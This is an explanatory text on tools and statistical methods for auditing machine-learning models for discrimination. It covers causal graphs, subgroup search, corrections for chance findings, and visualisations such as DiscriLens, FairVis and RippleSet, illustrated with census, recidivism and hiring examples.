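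Marital status could reasonably be treated as a proxy, since it nearly reveals sex in this sample and is only weakly related to loan repayment. Account status looks much more like a resolving attribute, because a lender obviously has reason to ask about an applicant's finances, and the women and men differ far less on it. But it could still be a proxy if, for example, couples usually kept their account in the husband's name. A married woman might then appear to have no account even though her household was as solvent as any other. To decide, Julia would need to know how the bank recorded accounts and whether account status predicted repayment as well for women as for men. In the case study, she relies on the two scores instead.

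A high correlation score means that a model could use the attribute to work out an applicant's sex, so it makes sense for Julia to examine high-scoring attributes first. But correlation can't distinguish proxies from resolving attributes. Ahn and Lin advise users to avoid highly correlated attributes as much as possible, which would give an admissions officer more reason to discard major (0.40) than Julia has to discard account status (0.28). The score also covers one attribute at a time, so it can miss several weakly correlated attributes that together reveal sex. Ahn and Lin acknowledge that choosing attributes takes domain knowledge and human judgement.

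Removing an attribute in FairSight changes the model, whereas relabelling one in DiscriLens changes only which people the audit compares. Julia therefore cannot record that account status justifies a difference. If she keeps the attribute, her ratio still counts any gap it causes.

### Causal graphs that users read or edit

A causal graph shows how a protected attribute affects the outcome, which a correlation score does not. In *Silva*, Yan, Gu and colleagues (2020) describe a system that learns such a graph from the data and displays it beside fairness metrics. In their example, an analyst studying predictions of reoffending expects sex to affect the outcome directly, but the graph shows that sex affects it through the number of prior offences.

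Silva's users can read the arrows in its graph, called edges, but cannot edit them. They choose which attributes the models use and which of those count as sensitive. For each combination they save, Silva calculates five metrics for three types of model, giving 15 values. Marking an attribute as sensitive also highlights its direct causes in the graph. Users have to judge by eye whether a route through the graph is acceptable. The arrows do not show how strong each influence is, which two people who tried the system wanted to know.

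Ghai and Mueller (2022), in *D-BIAS*, let users change the graph itself. The width of an edge shows the strength of the influence, and green and red show whether it is positive or negative. Orange edges are connections whose direction the discovery algorithm could not determine. Work proceeds in two stages:

- In the *refine* stage, the user corrects mistakes by adding, deleting, reversing or directing edges. A bar shows whether each correction makes the graph fit the data better or worse. The data stay as they are.
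- In the *debias* stage, the user deletes or weakens edges that are accurate but unfair. D-BIAS then generates new values for the attribute at the end of each edited edge and for everything downstream of it.

For an attribute with one cause, the new value is

new value = c + α·β·x + (1 − α)·β·r

Here x is the value of the cause, β is the strength of the edge, c is a constant and α is the share of the influence that the user keeps. The last term replaces the lost influence with a random number r, drawn from a distribution similar to that of x.

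Suppose a dataset has equal numbers of men and women, and the men work 42 hours a week on average and the women 36. With x = 1 for men and 0 for women, c is 36 and β is 6. Deleting the edge from sex to hours sets α to 0. Each person's hours then become 36 plus 6 times a random number that averages 0.5, so both sexes average 39 hours. Weakening the edge by half gives averages of 40.5 hours for men and 37.5 for women. A final step rescales the new values so that their overall average and spread match the original data.

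Ghai and Mueller apply this to 3,000 people from the Adult dataset, which comes from the 1994 US census and records whether each person earns more than $50,000. In the sample, 31% of men and 12% of women earn more than that. The graph contains four routes from gender to income. Ghai and Mueller delete the edges from gender to marital status, work class and weekly hours, but keep the edge from hours to income, which they consider socially desirable. This reduces the gap from 19 points to 6. A model trained on the new data is 75% accurate, compared with 82% for a model trained on the original records with gender removed. When they weaken two of the edges instead of deleting them, the gap is 9 points.

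Judging edges is more precise than judging whole attributes. A DiscriLens user who accepts hours as a resolving attribute also accepts any effect gender has on hours. A D-BIAS user can accept the effect of hours on income and still reject the effect of gender on hours. This is closer to the path-by-path judgement that Kilbertus and colleagues thought ideal but tedious.

The 6-point gap, however, is in records that D-BIAS has rewritten, in which women work about as much as men. Women who apply for a loan or a job will still be judged on their actual hours. A model that has learned from the edited data to reward long hours may therefore rank them lower than men, and much of the original gap could return.

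Edits in D-BIAS can also widen the gap, which grew to 37 points when Ghai and Mueller doubled the strength of the edges from gender to marital status and from marital status to income. The system logs edited edges so that a second person can check the changes.

### When the graph is wrong

Ghai and Mueller's own tests show how easily the discovery algorithm can make errors. They invented 4,000 job applicants, so they knew the true causes, and left scholastic aptitude out of the data. The algorithm wrongly connected test scores with college grades, probably because aptitude influenced both. In the COMPAS data, it drew an edge between age and race because the white defendants happened to be older on average.

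A missing edge hides a route to the outcome, a reversed edge can hide one too, and a false edge creates one. In the Adult graph, the algorithm first drew an arrow from marital status to gender. Ghai and Mueller reversed it because marriage can't determine a person's sex. Without that correction, D-BIAS's search would have missed two of the four routes from gender to income, because both begin with the arrow from gender to marital status.

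Other mistakes are harder to spot, and a measure of fit may not help because graphs with opposite arrows can fit the same data equally well. Monjezi, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *On the Robustness of Fairness Practices*, found this in the Adult data, where one algorithm could not determine whether gender affects occupation or the reverse. They generated data from two of the equally good graphs, trained models and removed various attributes. Some removals widened the gap in true positive rates by as much as 0.15 with data from the first graph, but every removal they tried narrowed it with data from the second. Dropping an attribute to make a model fairer, as Julia did, can therefore help or harm depending on the direction of an arrow, which the data do not determine.

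Different algorithms also produce different causal graphs. In *Causal Humility*, Zanna, Ferreira and colleagues (2026) applied three algorithms to the same attributes from the Adult dataset, and paths that matter for fairness were present in some graphs and absent or undecided in others.

*Auditing Path-Specific Fairness Across Causal Discovery Algorithms* (Nagesh, Khatibi and colleagues, 2026) compares causal graphs discovered by algorithms with one drawn up with a medical expert for 299 patients with heart failure. The best algorithm recovered 10 of the expert graph's 27 connections. The estimated direct effect of gender on death was −6.9% with the expert graph and +3.2% with a discovered one. The error bars were so wide that neither figure differed reliably from zero, so the change of sign is weak evidence. The change in the attributes' roles is more informative. Several attributes carried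 gender's influence to the outcome in the expert graph, but only one of them still did in the discovered graph. Those roles determine whether an auditor counts a difference as an effect of gender.

The usual remedy is to ask experts to correct a discovered graph. *The Causal Case Against Algorithmic Discrimination* (2022) considers this more reliable than discovery alone, but warns that experts can disagree or hold biased assumptions. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) calls expert knowledge necessary, but says there is no guarantee that experts will agree.

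Newer tools give users less control over the causal graph than D-BIAS did. In the interface in *I think this is fair* (2025), users view causal graphs of the training and test data for a credit model, then choose protected attributes and fairness metrics. The dashboard tested in *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias* (2026) lets users object to an edge, but the objection changes nothing elsewhere in the tool.

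*FairLoop* (2025) uses a decision tree to approximate a model that predicts the next step in a business process. Users can inspect and adjust the tree's branching rules, but they have to judge the effect of their changes by reading the tree, because FairLoop has no built-in fairness metrics. Its developers had not yet formally assessed how well it works.

### Results under several definitions

All these systems depend on choices that competent people can make differently. Wang and colleagues call customisation a double-edged sword because it brings in both the analyst's knowledge and their bias. They therefore advise comparing the results of several settings.

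The table illustrates such a check with the admissions example. It gives the number of subgroups that DiscriLens would flag under each definition, including only those that the resolving attributes create.

| Resolving attributes | Subgroups compared | Flagged at 3 points | Flagged at 5 points | Flagged at 9 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Score | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Major | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
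| Score and major | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If everyone agrees that test scores are a fair basis for admission, only the second and fourth rows remain in dispute. The verdict then depends on major at every threshold shown, so the university needs to find out why women apply to CS more often. An auditor who reported only one row would have assumed an answer to that question without disclosing it.

Comparing two definitions is harder than it needs to be in DiscriLens because its side-by-side view compares two models. The user has to switch between definitions and remember the first result. Silva comes closer to supporting this comparison because it plots the metrics for all saved combinations together. Each disputed attribute doubles the number of definitions, so the four attributes suggested to the professor would give 16. It therefore makes sense to vary only the labels that people dispute.

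The same approach works for uncertain graphs. In *Visual Analysis of Multi-outcome Causal Graphs* (2024), a study of health data, three clinical or public-health experts agreed that seeing the graphs from different algorithms together helped them decide what to edit. Zanna and colleagues propose the Causal Card, a written record of the assumptions and omissions behind a fairness claim and of how much the finding changes under other graphs. They accept "unresolved" as a result, and they want any action to be in proportion to the evidence.

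An auditor who runs many definitions could report only the most convenient one, so the auditor should list them before looking at the results. The list also has to include realistic alternatives. *The Fragility of Fairness* (2024), which tests how fairness results respond to changed assumptions, warns that unrealistic assumptions can give a false sense of security. If every definition in the student audit treated the parent on the form as a resolving attribute, the results might agree perfectly, but the audit would not have tested that choice.

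## How tools search for subgroups that a model treats differently

Once a user has settled on a definition, the next step is to find the subgroups that the model treats differently. The admissions example had four subgroups, few enough to check by hand, but real datasets have far more. A subgroup's description can require an attribute to be "yes", require it to be "no" or leave it out, so ten yes-or-no attributes allow 3¹⁰, or 59,049, descriptions. For 100 two-valued features, Sivaraman, Li and Perer (2025), in *Divisi*, count over 1.3 million such descriptions, or rules, even with at most three features per rule.

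Averages can hide the worst of these subgroups. In an illustration by Cabrera and colleagues, a classifier is between 66.6% and 72.2% accurate for every group that shares a single feature, but only 40% accurate for one combination of features. This can happen whenever a small subgroup is part of larger groups. If a classifier is right about 2 of 5 blue circles (40%) and 11 of 13 circles in other colours, it is right about 13 of all 18 circles, or 72.2%.

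Nobody knows an efficient general method for searching every subgroup. *Distribution-Specific Auditing For Subgroup Fairness* (2024) cites a proof that the task is equivalent to agnostic learning, which means finding the best available rule when no rule fits the data perfectly. Computer scientists believe this is intractable for all but the simplest kinds of subgroup. Tools therefore take shortcuts, such as skipping rare combinations, limiting the number of attributes or grouping similar people first.

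### How DiscriLens mines rules

DiscriLens looks for the circumstances in which a model treats the user's chosen protected group differently. After causal discovery has suggested the resolving attributes, the search takes three steps:

1. The software divides continuous attributes into ranges, such as more than 65 working hours a week. It chooses the ranges by minimum description length, a principle that accepts an extra cut only if the cut makes the data simpler to describe overall.
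2. FP-Growth, a standard data-mining algorithm, finds frequent combinations of attribute values, which become rules for predicting the model's output. It can skip most combinations, because adding a condition to a rare combination can only make it rarer.
3. The software pairs rules that differ only in the protected attribute and keeps the pairs whose outcomes differ by more than the threshold.

Two numbers describe a rule that people with the values s receive the favourable outcome:

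support = number of people with values s and Ŷ = 1

confidence = support / number of people with values s = P(Ŷ = 1 | s)

The risk difference is the gap between the confidences of two paired rules. DiscriLens then flags subgroups based on the user's threshold and attribute labels.

Wang and colleagues give examples from a model that predicts income in the Adult dataset. One rule has a support of 16 and a confidence of 0.9, so only about 18 people fit it. A pair of rules covers federal employees with an education level below 8 who work more than 65 hours a week. The model predicts a low income for 80% of the men and 100% of the women in this subgroup, which gives a risk difference of −20 points for the favourable prediction, a high income. DiscriLens would flag this subgroup at a threshold of 15 points, but not at the 25 points used in the student case.

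The whole process took about six minutes on a dual-core PC for 4,000 records with 14 features. Causal discovery took two minutes, FP-Growth one and the search for discriminatory pairs three. Related methods can be much faster. *Identifying Biased Subgroups in Ranking and Classification* (2021) extends frequent-pattern mining to score 100,000 combinations in about a dozen seconds. The method then uses Shapley values, a technique from game theory for dividing a total among contributors, to estimate how much each attribute value adds to a subgroup's gap.

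That method compares each subgroup with the overall average, whereas DiscriLens compares two groups inside each subgroup. This difference matters for intersectional subgroups. If sex is the protected attribute and race is part of the subgroup's description, DiscriLens compares black women with black men. It would find no gap if the model treated both groups equally badly. A second audit by race would compare black women with other women, but neither audit would compare black women with white men.

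### Suggested and similar groups in FairVis

A user who already suspects that a model treats a particular group differently can check with FairVis. She selects attributes, such as race and sex, or particular values of them, and the software creates the subgroups and calculates up to ten metrics for each.

For a user with no suspicion, FairVis suggests groups. It uses k-means, an algorithm that sorts people into K clusters so that the members of each have similar attribute values. The user chooses K, and a smaller K gives larger, looser clusters. Since no rule defines a cluster, FairVis describes it by the attributes on which its members agree most. It measures agreement by entropy, which for attribute i in cluster k is

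S(k, i) = − Σ (N(k, v) / N(k)) · log (N(k, v) / N(k))

N(k) is the size of the cluster, N(k, v) is the number of its members with value v, and the sum runs over all values of the attribute. With logarithms to base 2, a cluster that is 99% male has an entropy of 0.08 for sex, and an evenly split cluster has an entropy of 1. FairVis lists the attributes with the lowest entropy first and lets the user sort the clusters by any metric.

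In the COMPAS data, one of the clusters with the most false positives had 249 members, and its typical member was a white woman facing a felony charge. Its false positive rate was 39%, compared with about 29% overall. That rate is based on the roughly 137 members (about 55%) who did not reoffend, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 31% to 47%. Because the interval only just excludes the overall rate, and the cluster came from a list that puts the worst results first, the result is worth following up but is weak evidence of a real disparity.

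FairVis can also look for groups similar to one the user has selected. It adds up the Jensen–Shannon divergence over all attributes:

D(k, k′) = Σ JS(attribute's distribution in k, its distribution in k′)

The divergence is zero when two distributions are identical and greatest when they have no values in common. For two groups that the user has specified exactly, it just counts the attributes on which they differ. FairVis instead changes one or two values in a group's description and looks for surprising changes in performance. If two similar groups have very different error rates, the attribute that separates them may be important. If both do badly, the problem may affect a broader group.

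The suggested groups come from k-means clustering, which ignores the model's outputs, so people whom the model treats badly may be scattered over several groups. Cabrera and colleagues had not yet tested whether the suggested groups match those that users consider important.

### Slice Finder and Visual Auditor

Slice Finder searches for poor performance directly. Chung, Kraska and colleagues (2018), in *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation*, designed it for people who do not know in advance where a model fails. It works from the top down, starting with subgroups that have one condition, such as "doctorate", and adding conditions one at a time. For each subgroup it compares the average loss, a measure of prediction error, with the loss for everyone else. The effect size expresses the difference relative to how much individual losses vary:

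effect size = √2 · (loss in subgroup − loss in the rest) / √(variance in subgroup + variance in the rest)

By convention 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. A subgroup has to reach a minimum effect size and also pass a statistical test.

The search can use either a decision tree, which divides people into subgroups that cannot overlap, or lattice search, which allows overlaps. Chung and colleagues planted errors in known subgroups and tested whether the methods could find those subgroups. Lattice search was more accurate than the tree on synthetic data, and both did much better than k-means clustering. However, the planted subgroups were defined by only one or two conditions, which favours methods that look for short descriptions.

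Two features limit Slice Finder as a fairness tool. Once it reports a subgroup, it doesn't subdivide it, so if it reports women, it will not show that most of the harm falls on black women. It also looks for subgroups with high model error, whether or not the errors disadvantage them. In census data, the model's loss was 0.41 for men, 0.22 for women and 0.56 for people with doctorates. An auditor would need to know whether the errors helped or harmed people with doctorates before calling their higher loss discrimination.

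Visual Auditor (Munechika, Wang and colleagues, 2022) uses Slice Finder to search for subgroups and shows the results in an interactive display, where users can filter them by size, metric or attribute. It considers only subgroups defined by one or two attributes, to keep them easy to interpret. This limit could hide a problem confined to a group that takes three attributes to define, such as older women in part-time work. Munechika and colleagues criticise earlier tools for requiring users to know which groups are harmed, though FairVis had already suggested groups to users.

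### Chance findings in small subgroups

A search through thousands of subgroups will find gaps even if the model treats everyone alike. Suppose a subgroup has 20 women and 20 men, and each person has a 50% chance of approval. The gap exceeds 25 points whenever the numbers of approvals differ by six or more, which happens about 8% of the time. Among 100 independent subgroups of this size, a tool with a 25-point threshold would raise about eight false alarms. The risk depends heavily on size:

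| People in each of the two groups | Chance of a gap above 25 points | False alarms in 100 subgroups |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 26 |
| 20 | 8% | 8 |
| 50 | 1.2% | About 1 |
| 100 | 0.03% | Almost none |

When subgroups overlap, the average number of false alarms stays the same, but false alarms tend to occur together. If women over 50 have a low approval rate by chance, married women over 50 probably do too. Flags on several overlapping subgroups are therefore not independent confirmation of a problem.

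DiscriLens has this risk, since Wang and colleagues describe no significance test for its subgroups. In their student case, the tool flagged no subgroups in the training data but many in predictions for new students, most of them to the disadvantage of male students. The number did not rise in the same way for the much larger Adult dataset. Wang and colleagues suggest that models trained on large datasets are more stable, or that the new Adult records resembled the old ones more closely. Chance gaps in small subgroups could produce the same pattern.

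If 13 of 20 men and 7 of 20 women got loans, the difference in loan rates among those 40 people is a fact, regardless of the result of a statistical test. The auditor needs a test to say how the model will treat future applicants, because the difference could be due to chance.

The simplest protection is a minimum subgroup size. FairVis and Visual Auditor have sliders for setting it, and Divisi by default ignores subgroups with less than 1% of the records. But a high minimum also excludes small minorities, who may be the people most in need of an audit.

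Confidence intervals are more informative because they show how uncertain each gap is. For the loan example, the standard large-sample formula gives a 95% interval from about 0.4 to 60 points. This interval barely excludes zero, but a gap that large arises by chance 8% of the time, so the formula is unreliable here. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) uses the formula only when at least 30 people in each group received each outcome. Otherwise it uses a Bayesian method, which combines the counts with a prior assumption, by default that all rates are equally likely. For the loan example, this method gives an interval of roughly −1 to 54 points, so the data do not rule out equal treatment.

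Ferrara and colleagues also show that a fixed threshold can lead to both false alarms and missed disparities. For one small group in the COMPAS data, the gap exceeded a 10-point threshold in about half of 20 random divisions of the data, whereas their test gave the same result every time. For a large group in the Adult data, the gap stayed below 10 points but was too consistent to be chance. Such a small gap may still be unimportant in practice, so it makes sense that Slice Finder combines a test with a minimum effect size.

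Some groups are too small for any test. If a model refuses 90% of all applicants, there is a 35% chance that it will refuse all ten members of a group it treats no differently from the rest. Ferrara and colleagues calculate that, at this refusal rate, a group needs at least 35 members, all of them refused, before the result counts as significant.

*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) uses these intervals to score only the part of a gap that chance cannot explain. A gap of 30 points with an interval from 20 to 40 scores 20, and a gap scores zero if its interval includes zero. A score of zero can therefore mean either equal treatment or too little data, and a chart should distinguish the two.

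### Corrections for many tests

When a tool checks many subgroups, an interval for each one still isn't enough. Chung and colleagues calculate that eight tests, each with the usual 5% error rate, have a 34% chance of producing at least one false alarm. *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (2023) calls it "hardly surprising" to find some disparity across a rich collection of groups.

The Bonferroni correction divides the error rate by the number of tests, so 100 tests at an overall 5% require a level of 0.05% for each. This limits false alarms but can miss real gaps. With 20 people in each group and a true approval rate of 50%, a gap would have to reach 60 points, for example 16 approvals against 4, to count as significant.

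The less strict Benjamini–Hochberg procedure allows some false alarms but limits their expected share among the flagged subgroups. At a 5% limit, an auditor with 20 flagged subgroups would expect about one to be false. *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) uses this procedure and can test whether a gap differs from a chosen tolerance instead of from zero. That would suit a tool like DiscriLens, whose users already set a threshold.

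Slice Finder uses alpha-investing because an interactive search has no fixed number of tests. Alpha-investing starts with an allowance for false positives, uses some of it on each test, and adds to it whenever a test finds a significant difference. Slice Finder tests large subgroups first because their problems are more likely to be real.

Divisi splits the data into two parts, searches one for subgroups, and calculates the metrics it displays from the other. A gap that arose by chance in the first part will usually shrink in the second. However, the split leaves fewer people for each calculation, and a user who examines hundreds of results can still find some gaps that are due to chance.

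| Tool | What the user needs to start | Protection against chance |
|---|---|---|
| DiscriLens | A protected group, but not the circumstances | Minimum support and threshold; no significance test |
| FairVis | A suspected group, or nothing | Size filter |
| Slice Finder | No suspected group | Minimum effect size, significance test and alpha-investing |
| Visual Auditor | No suspected group | Slice Finder's search, with a size filter |
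| Divisi | No suspected group, or a rule to check | Minimum size and separate evaluation data |

### Search methods from 2025 and 2026

Recent methods search faster and work on new kinds of data. Divisi picks 100 records at random by default and considers only subgroups that contain at least one of them. At each step, it adds a condition to the 50 best rules, up to three conditions per rule. On a set of reviews with 2,000 features, it ran up to 100 times faster than lattice search.

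Searching from a random sample of records is faster but can miss small subgroups. A sample of 100 records has a 99% chance of including at least one member of a subgroup that makes up 5% of the data, but only a 63% chance for a subgroup that makes up 1%. Users can increase the sample size or sample only from records with the outcome they care about, such as errors.

*Bias Detection via Maximum Subgroup Discrepancy* (Němeček, Kozdoba and colleagues, 2025) uses mathematical optimisation to find the subgroup with the largest discrepancy without listing every subgroup. In an audit, the discrepancy is the difference between a subgroup's share of all favourable outcomes and its share of all unfavourable ones. Suppose a model approves 1,000 people and refuses 1,000. A subgroup of 20 people, all refused, has a discrepancy of only 2 points (0% against 2%). A subgroup of 400, with 150 approvals and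 250 refusals, has a discrepancy of 10 points (15% against 25%). The search would return the larger subgroup, although its refusal rate is much lower (62.5% against 100%).

The data this method needs grows only in proportion to the number of attributes, but the guarantee is loose. With ten yes-or-no attributes, the true discrepancy could exceed the measured one by up to 44 points at 95% confidence if each set has 1,000 people, and by up to about 4 points if each has 100,000. Typical errors should be smaller, since these bounds cover the worst case. The toolkit in *humancompatible.detect* (2025) includes this search for users who don't suspect a particular subgroup, and a separate function that checks a named subgroup against a tolerance.

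Most of these methods first cut continuous attributes into ranges, and a badly placed cut can hide a problem. *FairTree* (Debelak, 2026) avoids this by adapting a method for finding test questions that are unfair to some groups. To check age, FairTree sorts people from youngest to oldest and keeps a running total of how far each prediction error lies from the average. The total stays near zero if errors do not depend on age. If it drifts far enough, FairTree splits the group at the age where the total peaks and repeats the search in each part, with a Bonferroni correction.

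FairTree also separates bias from variance. An essay-scoring model might mark non-native speakers too low on average, which is bias, or mark some accurately and others arbitrarily, which is variance. Both are unfair, but an average error would reveal only the bias.

In simulations with no real difference between groups, FairTree's better version raised false alarms in 2% to 5% of runs. Debelak compared it with SliceLine, a faster method related to Slice Finder. At its default setting, SliceLine never found anything, and at a more sensitive setting it raised false alarms in 94% of runs with 100 people and 26% with 500. FairTree often misses bias against small minorities. In samples of 500, it detected a moderate bias in 91% of runs when the minority had 100 people, but in only 32% when it had 50. It can also identify the wrong attribute. When girls and boys preferred different essay topics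 and the model penalised one topic, FairTree singled out the topic in 66% of runs.

For face analysis, *CIFA* (2026) forms groups by combining demographic attributes with contextual ones. It ranks these groups by how much performance drops, and separates problems that appear only in combinations of attributes from those visible in a single attribute.

Other methods suit auditors who have no data on protected groups. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) examines a system that the Dutch student-finance agency used from 2012 to 2023 to select students for checks on their grants. The system gave higher risk scores to vocational students, younger students and those living near their parents. In 2024 the government apologised for indirect discrimination against students with a non-European migration background.

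One tool divides the data into clusters by repeatedly splitting the cluster in which the fairness metric varies most. It then tests the most deviant cluster on separate data, with a Bonferroni correction. People who cannot program can run it as a web application. In an audit of more than 250,000 students, the cluster with the most high-risk ratings contained more vocational students, more students who lived near their parents and more people aged 15–18 or 25–50.

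Holstege and colleagues point out that this matches the groups already known to have suffered. But the cluster largely repeats the system's own scoring rules, which anyone could have read directly. The link to migration background came from the national statistics office's figures. Without them, an auditor would have needed to know enough about Dutch students to suspect that vocational education and living near their parents were related to ethnicity.

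## Showing how discrimination varies across subgroups

An audit can miss affected subgroups if it combines their results into one average. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 4 million job applications to 156 employers. All the applicants had played online games made by one company, pymetrics, whose models used their game results to recommend or not recommend them for a position.

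The researchers looked for adverse impact, the US term for a selection rate that is much lower for one group than for another. They used the four-fifths rule, which starts from a ratio:

impact ratio = group's selection rate / selection rate of the most selected group

The rule counts a gap as adverse impact if the ratio is below 0.8 and the gap is statistically significant, meaning that z is at least 1.96:

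z = (s₁ − s₂) / √(p · (1 − p) · (1/n₁ + 1/n₂))

Here s₁ and n₁ are the selection rate and number of applicants in the most selected group, s₂ and n₂ are the same figures for the group being examined, and p is the selection rate of the two groups combined.

Across all positions, the models recommended 58.3% of White applicants, 56.8% of Hispanic applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The lowest impact ratio is 0.90, which passes. But when Bommasani and colleagues tested each position separately, 10.6% of positions showed adverse impact against Black applicants, and those positions received 25.9% of all applications from Black applicants. Another 5.3% showed adverse impact against Asian applicants and received 14.7% of all applications from Asian applicants. If the models had recommended these applicants at the rate of the most selected group, 11,513 more applications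 from Black applicants and 29,320 more from Asian applicants would have gone forward.

Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), the researchers' plain-language account, explains how this can happen with an imaginary tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs but rarely for finance jobs. Suppose 100 Black and 100 White applicants apply for each kind of job. If the tool recommends 70 Black and 50 White applicants for warehouse jobs, and 30 Black and 50 White applicants for finance jobs, each group gets 100 recommendations. The ratio of Black to White recommendations is then 1 overall but 0.6 in finance.

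Grouping positions by occupation still hid most of the adverse impact. In computing and mathematical jobs, the impact ratio for Black applicants was 0.81, just above the 0.8 limit, although 16.7% of those positions showed adverse impact against them.

This statistical analysis supports breaking results down by position, but it didn't test a visual tool, so it can't show that a chart would help anyone do so. Adverse impact also doesn't prove that an employer broke the law, and Bommasani and colleagues could not tell whether a less discriminatory procedure would have served the same purpose.

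The four-fifths rule comes from hiring guidelines that the EEOC plans to withdraw. According to the National Law Review, the agency's agenda projected a final rule in November 2026, to take effect in January 2027. Experts quoted in *Disparate Impact Shift Puts HR in a Compliance 'Gray Area'* (Maurer, 2026) advise employers to keep checking for adverse impact anyway.

### Four aspects of discrimination

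The hiring study has an example of each of the four aspects of discrimination that the DiscriLens goals cover.

| Aspect | Question | Example from the hiring study |
|---|---|---|
| **Degree** | How large is the gap? | The impact ratio for one position |
| **Size** | How many people does it affect? | 39,986 applications from Black applicants to positions with adverse impact against them |
| **Condition** | Which attribute values describe the affected people? | The position they applied for |
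| **Distribution** | How does the gap vary among and within subgroups? | Adverse impact against Black applicants in 16.7% of computing and mathematical positions, but 3.1% of sales positions |

A single number cannot show how discrimination varies across subgroups. Suppose a university has 100 female and 100 male applicants in each combination of major and score. The table shows three patterns of risk difference, in percentage points.

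| Subgroup | Even gap | Concentrated gap | Opposite gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| CS, low score | −10 | −40 | −30 |
| CS, high score | −10 | 0 | −30 |
| EE, low score | −10 | 0 | +10 |
| EE, high score | −10 | 0 | +10 |
| **Average** | **−10** | **−10** | **−10** |

In every pattern, the university accepts 40 fewer women than men. Yet at a 25-point threshold, DiscriLens would flag no subgroup in the first pattern, one in the second and two in the third. The auditor would also look for different causes, because an even gap might mean that the model uses sex directly, while a concentrated gap suggests a cause specific to low-scoring CS applicants.

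Other summary numbers leave out different information. The largest gap (10, 40 and 30 points in the three patterns) doesn't reflect how many people it affects. The average absolute gap is 10 points in both the first and second patterns and 20 in the third, so it doesn't distinguish the first two. None of these numbers shows which applicants are disadvantaged.

Even the degree of discrimination depends on the measure used. If a model selects 3% of one group and 5% of another, the impact ratio is 0.6 and the risk difference is 2 percentage points. If it selects 76% and 95%, the ratio is 0.8 and the difference is 19 points. With enough applicants, the four-fifths rule would flag the first case but not the second, whereas DiscriLens with a 5-point threshold would flag the second but not the first.

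Size also needs a clear unit. Stanford HAI reports that 26% of Black applicants applied to positions with adverse impact against them, but in the paper 26% is the share of Black applicants' applications that went to such positions. The share of Black applicants who applied to at least one such position was 30.7%.

### Views of degree and size

The DiscriLens scatter plot has one point per flagged subgroup. The horizontal axis shows the risk difference and the vertical axis shows the number of people, so a user can distinguish a severe gap affecting a few people from a moderate one affecting many. Moving the threshold slider on the horizontal axis also filters the other views.

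The scatter plot does not show whether two points represent some of the same people. Suppose one flagged subgroup has 60 students who often join discussions, another has 50 who often raise a hand, and 20 students belong to both. Adding the sizes gives 110, but only 90 students are affected.

FairVis focuses on comparing subgroups across several metrics. Each metric has a strip plot, a horizontal scale that shows every subgroup as a short line and marks the average for the whole dataset. When the user points at a subgroup in one plot, FairVis highlights it in the others, so she can see whether a group with good accuracy also has a high false positive rate.

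Cabrera and colleagues use the COMPAS data to show how discrimination can vary across subgroups. Their hypothetical data scientist creates all combinations of race and sex and finds that African-American men have the highest false positive rate, 43%, compared with about 29% overall. The model's accuracy is very similar for African-American and white men, so a chart of accuracy alone would have hidden the difference in false positive rates.

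Cabrera and colleagues considered a scatterplot matrix, which plots every metric against every other. FairVis has ten metrics, so the matrix would need 45 plots, compared with ten strips. Many of the patterns in those plots would also result from simple arithmetic, because all ten metrics are calculated from the same four counts of correct and incorrect predictions. The strips become crowded when there are many subgroups, and they show how each subgroup scores on a metric but not how large the subgroup is.

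### Views of the condition

In the DiscriLens attribute matrix, each row is a subgroup, each column is an attribute, and the filled part of a cell marks the values that members must have. Colour shows which group is at a disadvantage, and a stronger colour means a larger gap. DiscriLens puts subgroups with the same resolving attribute values under one heading row, which the user can open to see narrower subgroups. It places rows with similar members next to each other.

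Each row starts with a small symbol whose radius represents the number of people and whose two arcs show the rates of favourable outcomes for the protected group and everyone else. The arcs show information that is lost in the risk difference, since rates of 5% and 30% give the same 25-point gap as 70% and 95%.

In the student data, a machine-learning expert used the matrix to find that every subgroup flagged for one model consisted of students with more than seven days of absence. The charts above the columns showed that the model predicted high scores for almost all students with fewer absences. This may explain the pattern, since it left little room for a gap between boys and girls. The model's predictions therefore vary mainly among students with more absences, but the finding does not show that absence causes the unequal treatment.

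FairVis shows how a subgroup's attributes are distributed by drawing its histograms over those of the whole dataset. Users can add a second subgroup in another translucent colour. These histograms can suggest why a model performs badly on a subgroup. Cabrera and colleagues give the example of married white men from the United States with a high-school education, whose true outcomes differ. A model with only those attributes cannot tell them apart. Collecting another relevant attribute might help, whereas adjusting the cut-off would only change which errors the model makes.

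The histograms show one attribute at a time, however. If half of a subgroup is over 50 and half works part-time, the histograms look the same whether or not those are the same people.

### How RippleSet shows overlaps

An Euler diagram draws each set as a closed shape and shows shared members where the shapes overlap. It works well for two or three sets. Three sets can create seven regions, but seven sets can create 127, and the outlines then cross so often that a reader struggles to follow any one of them.

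RippleSet, the DiscriLens view of overlapping subgroups, divides people by the exact combination of subgroups to which they belong. Each combination gets its own circle, and the circles do not overlap. In the example of students who join discussions and raise their hands, there would be three circles:

- 40 students who belong only to the discussion subgroup
- 20 who belong to both
- 30 who belong only to the hand-raising subgroup

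Circles from the same subgroup sit next to each other. Selecting the discussion subgroup draws an outline around the first two circles, so its 60 members can still be seen as one group.

Each small mark inside the circles represents a person. Solid marks are favourable predictions and hollow marks are unfavourable ones. Round marks represent the protected group and square marks everyone else. Colour shows the risk difference, as in the attribute matrix, but it is easy to misread here because a risk difference describes a group. A strongly coloured mark means that the person belongs to a subgroup with a large risk difference, not that the model treated that person unfairly.

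The same expert used RippleSet to see variation within a subgroup. The strongest colour appeared among students who had missed more than seven days, raised their hands between 23 and 50 times, viewed a moderate number of announcements and had their father recorded as the responsible parent. This subgroup contained three clusters of different strengths. When he opened its rows in the attribute matrix, he found that the gap was larger for male students who were very active in discussions, which the average for the whole subgroup would have hidden.

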